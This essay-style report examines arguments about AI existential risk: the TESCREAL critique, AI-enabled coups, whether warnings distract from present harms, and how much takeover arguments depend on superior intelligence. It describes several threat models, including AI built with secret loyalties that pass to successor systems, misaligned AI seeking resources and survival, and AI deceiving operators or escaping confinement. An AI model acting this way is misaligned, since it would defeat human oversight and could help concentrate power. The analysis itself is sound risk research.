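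The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the hopes and fears about superintelligence to seven overlapping ideological movements, known by the acronym TESCREAL. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their paper of the same name. The movements include transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from eugenics, the attempt to breed "better" people, and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. On this view, the AI paradise and the AI apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin". DAIR, Gebru's research institute, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the movement produces systems that "harm marginalized groups and centralize power", and uses the language of safety to escape accountability.

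A common ancestry would help explain why some of the same people fund AI, build it and warn about it, but it cannot show that the warnings are false. Francis Galton founded eugenics, but scientists still use the statistical idea of correlation that he developed. The ancestry also doesn't explain every warning, since Wiener reached his by thinking about automatic factories and missiles.

Gebru and Torres also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on history. They say nobody can design proper tests for a system meant to do everything, so developers should build systems with limited, well-defined jobs. Such systems would be easier to control and less useful to anyone who wanted to replace a whole government. They would not rule out tyranny, because a police state can still use a system that only recognises faces.

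### When nobody can refuse an order

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a few people could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. They then consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking, and describe three ways in which it could help a plotter:

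- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve the public while serving one person. Systems that design their successors could pass the loyalty on.
- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves, and so have millions of expert planners and hackers that nobody else could match.

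They combine all three in an invented story. The head of a national AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He orders them to build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, including the ones that run the army's drones and tanks. When he disagrees with the president about a war, he has robots surround the White House.

Coups have failed because people refused to cooperate. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, but officials would not work with him, workers went on a general strike, and he gave up within days. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If obedient AI had been doing those jobs, the ministries would have kept working under Kapp and the assault on the parliament would have gone ahead.

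The possibility of refusal also deters leaders from attempting a coup. Suppose a coup needs twenty commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all twenty obey is only about 12%. If AI replaces eighteen of them, the chance that the remaining two both obey is 81%. Fewer people would also need to know about the plot, so fewer could warn anyone.

Real commanders watch one another, so their choices are not independent. A leader can also sometimes get around a refusal. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and the army went ahead without him. Human refusal is an unreliable protection, but a leader who gives an unpopular order normally has to worry that people will refuse to carry it out.

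After a coup, a new dictator usually still has to keep his generals and police chiefs happy. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI could replace even the people who supported the coup. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that, over many years, loses its reasons to please its citizens, whereas a coup could remove those reasons in a day.

One objection is that no army is close to running without people. Davidson and colleagues reply that a plotter might need to control only part of it, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. But in many of those coups, the other soldiers stood aside because they expected the plotters to win or did not much mind if they did. They might be less willing to stand aside for one person commanding robots.

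Developers already train models to refuse some requests, such as for help with building a bomb, and they could train military systems to refuse illegal orders. But while each soldier in an army of 100,000 might decide to disobey, copies of one model would probably all make the same decision. Whoever trained the model would have strongly influenced that decision long before the order came. Protection against a coup would then depend on who controls the training and whether outsiders can inspect it.

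### Where protection against one danger worsens the other

In a machine takeover, the AI pursues its own goal, while in an AI-enabled coup it serves the people who control it. Many safeguards would help against both. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits, monitoring, openness about what AI systems can do, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. Other measures reduce one risk but increase the other. The most difficult of these is obedience, because an AI that always followed orders would avoid misalignment but would also be very useful to a dictator.

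| Measure | Effect on the risk of machine takeover | Effect on the risk of a human coup |
|---|---|---|
| Audit AI for hidden goals and loyalties | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Train AI to obey its operators | Lowers it, since people can correct the AI | Raises it, since the AI will obey a plotter |
| Train AI to refuse illegal orders | May raise it, if the AI also resists correction | Lowers it |
| Put the most advanced AI in one secure project | May lower it, by ending a reckless race | Raises it, by giving a few people exclusive access |
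| Spread powerful AI widely | May raise it, since any owner could lose control | Lowers it, since nobody has a decisive lead |

People who fear a race between companies have a good reason to want a single project, because one careful developer could take its time and guard its models against theft. But its leaders could use the same security concerns to keep everyone else away from the models. A partial solution would be to let outsiders, such as auditors who report to parliament, inspect the training and the record of commands without being able to copy the model. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, so they want the safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

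Leaders can also use fear of a coup as an excuse to carry one out. When Davidson posted a summary of the work on LessWrong, a reader warned that leaders might respond by installing their own allies to supervise the AI companies.

Another reader asked whether a human takeover might be good news if it prevented a machine takeover. Suppose a machine takeover has a 20% chance of happening and would destroy all the value of humanity's future, while rule by a small group of people would destroy a tenth of it. A human takeover that was certain to prevent the machine takeover would then cut the expected loss from 20% of that value to 10%.

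The best reply in that discussion was that a coup would not reliably prevent a machine takeover. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and they could not easily use people to check on it, because most people would oppose the plot. A misaligned AI could keep the power, or leave the human leader in place as a figurehead who believed he was in charge. If the AI did hand over power, it was probably fairly well aligned, so there was less danger of a machine takeover to begin with. Davidson also rejects the assumption about value, and has argued that one person ruling the world might be even worse than AI doing so.

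### Do the warnings distract people from present harms?

Another complaint is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does now. In 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a journal article about how people discuss such risks in public, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

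In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this happens to public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose one to fit the results. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

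One group of participants read five news headlines about AI as an existential risk, each with a short introduction. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

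The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group. The p-value, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses, is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

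| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

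Only one of the seven ratings fell, and that drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This is good evidence against a large distraction effect on people's stated concerns, though the experiments could have missed a small one. The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, so she was probably not trying to defend the warnings.

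The experiments could not show how years of warnings affect people, since participants read five headlines once. Participants could also rate every harm highly, whereas a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among them. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

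The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in 2021, mainly to regulate uses of AI such as hiring and policing. During the wave of existential warnings in 2023, negotiators kept those rules and added others for the most powerful general-purpose models. Negotiators could evidently deal with both, but nobody knows what they would have done with the time if there had been no warnings. The warnings' effect on funding is even harder to judge. A grant for research on superintelligence can't also pay for a study of biased hiring software, but the donor might otherwise have given the money to something unrelated to AI.

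Existential warnings may not hold people's attention for long. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they concluded that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners against AI takeover have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Some of these harms also add to future dangers. For example, a government that uses AI to watch its critics hurts them now and gains a tool that would help a future dictator.

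### Do AI companies gain from the warnings?

When a company warns that its product could take over the world, it also advertises the product's power. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies such as OpenAI adopted the term "AGI", which became "central to their marketing efforts". Gebru and Torres add that companies can present themselves as protectors of humanity while releasing unsafe products. Expensive safety rules might also keep out smaller competitors.

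Chiang, a critic of these companies, considered whether the warnings were a ploy to distract people from what the companies do with users' data. He decided that they were probably sincere, because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have had an excellent motive to issue the loudest warnings, was complacent about AI at the time.

Many people who warn about AI have no product to sell. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio are professors, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit superintelligence, so its warnings are unlikely to be marketing for the technology. People who give such warnings can still gain donations, book sales or attention, but so can their critics.

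The heads of AI companies have a conflict of interest that could bias them in either direction. They can make their products seem powerful by sounding alarmed, or help keep regulators away by sounding reassuring. Their general statements about the danger are therefore weak evidence for or against it. Specific disclosures, such as OpenAI's reports of agents that broke into other organisations' systems, are more useful because the organisations involved can check them.

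## How much of the worry rests on comparing intelligence?

Researchers have begun to collect and sort the reasons people give for worrying about AI. In a large set of podcast interviews, few arguments relied on superior intelligence alone, but about half included it as one of several premises. Academic papers seem to rely on it more heavily, mainly because they give so little detail about where an AI would get chips, electricity and helpers. Most arguments about gradually losing control would still work if AI were cheaper than people but not more intelligent, while most arguments for a sudden takeover would not.

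### Where podcast guests part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, technology executives and others. They used episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, except two they could not obtain.

Language models first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. They then split each summary into conclusions and premises, and sorted the premises into five kinds: facts, forecasts, claims about what causes what, definitions and value judgements. They also added any premise that an argument needed but the guest had left unsaid. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final choice.

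The guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them, the models judged that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The researchers then looked for the premises that clashed, and separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled a root disagreement.

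One pair consists of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards as they go, much as they spent decades refining the turbojet. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, it would take the most complex software ever written, running without a single bug for a century or more. The models found seven clashes between them, three of which were roots:

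- Will AI improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up?
- Could good AI systems undo the harm done by rogue ones?
- Does humanity's record of finding countermeasures apply to a disaster that allows no second try?

LeCun accepts that superintelligence will come and still isn't worried, so the two men agree that machines will become more intelligent than people.

The table shows the average make-up of the root disagreements about existential risk, next to the make-up of the arguments themselves.

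| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The guests cited many facts but seldom disagreed about them. They also seldom disagreed about values, which is unsurprising, since hardly anyone wants humanity to go extinct. The method can detect disagreements about values. When Koçak and colleagues applied it to arguments about AI companions, value judgements made up about 30% of the root disagreements.

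These shares do not measure how much of the worry depends on comparing intelligence, because "more intelligent beings control less intelligent ones" and "companies will replace workers with AI if it is cheaper" are both causal claims. Telling them apart requires looking at each argument.

### Counting the arguments

In an appendix, Koçak and colleagues group the pessimistic arguments about existential risk into 32 causal stories under five themes. The themes contain 35, 35, 16, 16 and 13 conclusions. These add up to 115, more than the 106 pessimistic conclusions, because some conclusions count more than once.

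The story closest to the comparison argument is "Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable". In this story, AI surpasses people, and because a vastly more intelligent being can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, people cannot control it or bargain with it. Its 6 placements, 5% of the 115, came from four speakers.

The most common story, with 14 placements from 12 speakers, is about a misaligned superintelligence. The AI in this story has superior ability, but it also has goals with no place for people and seeks resources and survival to achieve them, as instrumental convergence predicts. Several other stories also combine superior ability with something else.

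The classification below sorts the stories by how much they depend on superior ability. It was made for this report and does not come from Koçak and colleagues.

| Role of superior ability | Stories, with number of placements | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Does nearly all the work | Intelligence gap (6) | 6 (5%) |
| One premise among several | Misaligned superintelligence (14); self-improving AI that escapes control (10); progress that outpaces safety work (9); AI as successor species (7); minds too alien to understand (5); failures that nobody can undo (3); two others (1 each) | 50 (43%) |
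| Not needed | Technology in general outpacing human control (11); people using concentrated AI power (7); complacency (6); hostile uprising (4); unsafe systems used on a larger scale (4); 18 others (27 in all) | 59 (51%) |

Some of these decisions are debatable. In the story about a successor species, AI systems "reach or exceed" human ability, so matching humans might be enough. If that story moved to the bottom row, the share of placements that use superior ability at all would fall from 49% to 43%. Superintelligence appears in the last step of the story about concentrated power, but a ruler could do most of what the story describes with weaker AI. Moving that story up would raise the share to 55%.

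The bottom row is also large partly because many of its stories are not about machines in charge. One is about malicious people using AI to cause mass destruction, and another is the complaint that talk of an AI uprising hides the harm AI does today. A fairer comparison might use only the theme about whether people can align and control AI. In that theme, the intelligence gap accounts for 6 of 35 placements (17%), still a small minority.

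Even people who emphasize superintelligence often name the specific abilities they have in mind. In his interview, Yudkowsky said the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators, talk its way out of confinement or get past security measures. Each of these is a mechanism of control that researchers can test for separately.

Optimists also draw conclusions from superior intelligence. In four of their 101 placements, they argue that a truly intelligent machine would weigh many goals and understand ethics, so it would not pursue a single catastrophic aim. In another, they argue that a superintelligence would be so far above people that the two would have nothing to fight over. If a large gap in intelligence can be used to argue for both doom and safety, the conclusions depend mostly on assumptions about the machine's goals.

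The most common reassurance, with 10 placements, is that no credible path leads to superintelligence any time soon. The advances of 2026 have made this much less convincing. It also doesn't answer the arguments in the bottom row, which would be worrying even if AI stayed below the human level. A reassurance that addresses the question more directly, with three placements, is that the danger comes from losing control rather than from intelligence, and that people can keep control of very intelligent tools.

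### How far to trust the count

All of these arguments come from one podcast, whose host chooses the guests and steers the conversation. Someone who interviewed army officers, tax officials and trade unionists would probably hear more about dependence and obedience. The last episode is from March 2026, before that summer's incidents with AI agents. The arguments were also sorted by topic, so one about people losing economic influence may have ended up under employment instead of existential risk.

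Two doctoral students checked the first part of the models' work. They extracted the arguments from 30 summaries themselves and then read what the models had produced. Both accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation, and neither found anything invented. Language models had also written the summaries, so this check could not catch mistakes in them.

The tally depends on the grouping of arguments into stories, which the students did not check. DeepSeek and Claude both supported 74% of the final stories about existential risk, so about a quarter had the support of only one model. The stories also overlap. If a guest said that a superintelligence would have bad goals *and* that people could not outwit it, the argument could have gone into either of two stories. The 5% figure is therefore uncertain, but even if the true number were twice as high, it would be only about a tenth of the total.

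The more serious problem is that counting how often people state an argument doesn't measure how much they depend on it. Before criticising the basic case for an AI catastrophe, Grace sets it out, writing that AI systems would get power and resources more easily than people "because of the AI having far greater intelligence". The case also has premises about agents and their goals, so it would fall in the middle row of the table. But it gives intelligence as the only reason the machines would gain power, which may be its weakest step.

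### What academic papers leave out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for this kind of gap in the academic literature. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, for papers that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that mentioned uncontrollable or rogue AI. They found 233 entries, removed 45 duplicates and discarded those that covered the subject only in passing. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

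Many of the papers define AI largely by comparing it with humans, citing the Turing test, victories at chess and Go, and lists of skills in which a machine would have to outdo people. The reviewers object that success in a closed game is weak evidence of general ability. Other papers tie the danger to consciousness or self-awareness, which the main arguments that AI could take over do not require.

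Almost none of the papers discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. Bareis and colleagues complain that the papers treat AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. They mention three exceptions. Singler examined how stories about an AI apocalypse affect people's ideas of the future and of themselves. Thorstad argued that hardware and research would run into bottlenecks. Leggett compared out-of-control AI to companies, which already manipulate people in pursuit of profit, an argument similar to Ted Chiang's about Silicon Valley.

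These findings fit the best-known takeover stories, which also tend to rely on the machine's cleverness to get past practical obstacles. If an author doesn't say who would supply the machine with electricity, readers have to assume it would be clever enough to arrange this.

But the search explains part of the result. A search for "rogue AI" and "human extinction" will mostly find papers about machines that act on their own. A paper about voters losing influence once the state no longer needs their taxes might contain none of the search terms. The cut-off date also matters, because the accounts of gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups and *AI 2027* all appeared in 2025. Together they discuss taxes, soldiers and factories at length.

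The choice of databases also leaves out much of the debate. Bareis and colleagues included only original articles, because they expected peer review to guarantee better arguments. That excludes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking, although many of the 81 papers respond to ideas of this kind. The reviewers acknowledge that their sample does not cover every view in the field and cite an earlier survey, which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate.

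A paper that defines AI by comparison with people does not necessarily make the comparison argument either. Dung, whose work is among the 81 papers, says that a dangerous AI would presumably have to surpass people in some strategically important areas, such as planning, persuasion or hacking. But he also attributes a motive to the machine. Turchin, another author in the sample, assumes that AI will become an existential risk as soon as it reaches the human level, without having to surpass people. The reviewers describe tendencies in words such as "many" and "a considerable proportion" rather than counts, so it is impossible to say how many papers infer power from intelligence.

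Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible problems that policymakers should put first. This conclusion goes further than their evidence. An argument that leaves out chips is incomplete, but a shortage of chips might only delay the outcome. Some of the authors they criticise may also have left such matters out because others had already covered them.

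A few papers avoid comparing intelligence. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest starting from what needs protection, such as the right to life, security and property. Such rules would apply to any AI system that threatened those rights, however intelligent, including a self-driving car or a robotic cleaner.

### Intelligence as an excuse for power

The step from intelligence to power seems obvious to many people, even though it has little support. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, offers a historical explanation. People have long used claims about intelligence to justify ruling over others, so it seems natural to them that a more intelligent machine would rule.

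Plato wanted philosophers to govern, which was a radical proposal. His pupil Aristotle used differences in mental ability to defend the society he already lived in. He wrote that "from the hour of their birth, some are marked out for subjection", and that those without enough reason were slaves by nature. He argued on the same grounds that men should rule women and humans should rule other animals.

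For much of the next two thousand years, Europeans justified power in other ways, such as by divine will or inheritance, and often valued piety above cleverness. Cave thinks Aristotle's argument returned from the seventeenth century onwards because it was useful. Opponents of hereditary rule wanted government by the talented, and colonial powers wanted a reason to take other people's land. In the nineteenth century, scientists tried to quantify the supposed hierarchy, at first by measuring skulls.

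Intelligence tests then served the same purpose. During the First World War, American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank races in a 1923 book, which contributed to much stricter immigration laws. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences had no basis. Cave writes in *Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, that calling someone intelligent or unintelligent has always also been a judgement about what they are permitted to do.

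People who grow up with this idea might well expect intelligent machines to enslave them. Cave adds that it would explain the researcher Kate Crawford's observation that the loudest warnings about superintelligence came from affluent white men. In his view, they had the most to lose because their claim to superior intelligence had justified their position for centuries.

Crawford's observation is weaker evidence than it looks. Affluent white men also run most of the companies that build AI and have long had the easiest access to newspapers, so they would be prominent on almost any side of the question. Some of the best-known sceptics, including LeCun and Pinker, belong to the same group. One optimistic guest on the podcast attributed the warnings to clever men's anxiety about their status, but that argument accounts for only 1 of the optimists' 101 placements.

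This explanation also fits only part of the fear's history. Cave cites Čapek's *R.U.R.* as an early fantasy about intelligent machines, but its robots win mainly by numbers and force. If Aristotle's idea were the main source of the fear, we would expect superior intelligence to feature prominently from the start, but it became the usual basis for the fear only much later. Cave's account fits the version that has spread since Turing better.

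Even a correct account of where a belief came from doesn't show that it is false, because that depends on the evidence for it. The same applies to the link to eugenics that Gebru and Torres describe. *Warning intelligence not included* (Cambridge University Press, 2017) accepts Cave's history but still advises people to be wary of truly intelligent machines that act on their own. It attributes the danger to an unequal distribution of intelligence, whoever has more. Cave himself says that the political use of intelligence does not discredit its scientific study.

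Aristotle thought the more intelligent *ought* to rule. Russell and Hinton say that the more intelligent may well end up ruling, and both want to prevent it, so someone can reject Aristotle's view completely and still share their worry.

Cave's history weakens one piece of evidence for the comparison argument, the colonial conquests. Many people believe that intelligence brings power because the powerful have so often been described as more intelligent. But the colonial powers won with ships, guns, disease and local allies, and then cited their victories as proof of superior minds. Anyone who uses those conquests to support the argument is repeating the conquerors' own excuse. The gorillas are a better example because humans and gorillas really do differ in mental ability, although shared culture explains much of what people did with that difference.

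Colonial history also shows that rule by the powerful need not end in extinction. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from Grace's research group, includes the objection that most colonised countries eventually regained their independence. This is somewhat reassuring about extinction but much less so about domination, since many of those countries waited generations for independence.

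### Replacing "more intelligent"

One way to test how much the worry depends on superior intelligence is to imagine AI systems that never become more intelligent than a competent professional but are much cheaper to employ than people, much faster, or far more numerous.

AI systems would still need enough ability to do the work. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* notes that a calculator is better than any human at sums but does not dominate anyone. Calculators are also cheap, fast and built into billions of phones, so those qualities are not enough for dominance either.

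Gradual disempowerment is the clearest case of an argument that doesn't need AI to be more intelligent than people, because AI only has to be good enough and cheap. AI Impacts lists a related argument, in which people hand over most decisions because AI has become much better at making them. Lower cost would be enough reason there too, at least for the many decisions where price matters more than a small loss of quality. AI-enabled coups don't require superior intelligence either, because they need soldiers and officials who obey, and these don't have to be brilliant.

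Wiener's argument depends on speed. A slow machine that misunderstood its instructions would give people time to correct it, however cheap it was. AI Impacts also treats speed as a separate danger. In *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, Grace, Young and Hart (2024) quote Carlsmith's warning that if highly capable agents follow soon after the first serious incidents, researchers and governments will have little time to learn from them. In that version, the danger comes from the speed of AI progress, and not necessarily from the speed of the AI itself.

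Speed also explains much of AI's measured lead in persuasion. When researchers limited AI to roughly human speed and length, it was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters. More copies would reach more people without making any one conversation more persuasive.

The argument that AI could take over by violence is harder to defend. A hundred thousand fast copies of a good engineer could achieve a great deal, but they would face millions of engineers with AI tools of their own. Numbers help only if the copies work together. Insects are found everywhere, yet they do not decide what happens to people. A forum version of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* attributes human dominance over other animals to superior "cognitive and coordination abilities", and coordination may matter as much as cognitive ability.

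Many takeover stories end with a secretly invented weapon, and this is the part that depends most on superior intelligence. If the machines were only as good as the best human scientists, governments with similar machines could invent the same weapon or a defence against it. The plotters might gain a lead by working faster, but building and testing the weapon would still take time.

Someone could object that the test wrongly treats speed and numbers as separate from intelligence. Bostrom counts a mind that works much faster than a human one, or a very large group of co-operating minds, as kinds of superintelligence. He has a point if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, because a million tireless professionals would achieve more in more situations than any person could. But the distinction is still useful in practice, because a law that bans systems above some level of ability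 would not cover a million ordinary agents, and officials can count copies more easily than they can measure intelligence. The objection also doesn't apply to "cheaper", since a lower price does not make anything more intelligent.

In the table, "partly" means that the change leaves a weaker version of the argument.

| Argument | If AI is only cheaper | If AI is only faster | If AI is only more numerous |
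|---|---|---|---|
| People rule gorillas, so more intelligent machines would rule people | No | Partly, since a fast mind can out-plan a slow one | Partly, if the copies co-operate |
| Machines design better machines (intelligence explosion) | Partly, by paying for more research | Partly, though experiments still take time | Partly, for the same reason |
| Power helps with almost any goal, so agents have a reason to seek it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
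| A misaligned AI defeats humanity by force | No, except by making more copies affordable | Partly | Partly |
| A secret invention gives AI a decisive advantage | No | Partly | Partly |
| Machines follow bad instructions before anyone can stop them | No | Yes | Partly, if every copy makes the same mistake |
| AI persuades people on a large scale | Yes, by reaching more of them | Yes | Yes, by reaching more of them |
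| People hand over the economy and the state bit by bit | Yes | Yes, where slow firms lose business | Partly, if employers want the extra workers |
| A few people seize power with obedient AI | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A ruler that nobody can remove dominates people, however kind it is | Yes, once it has power | Yes, once it has power | Yes, once it has power |
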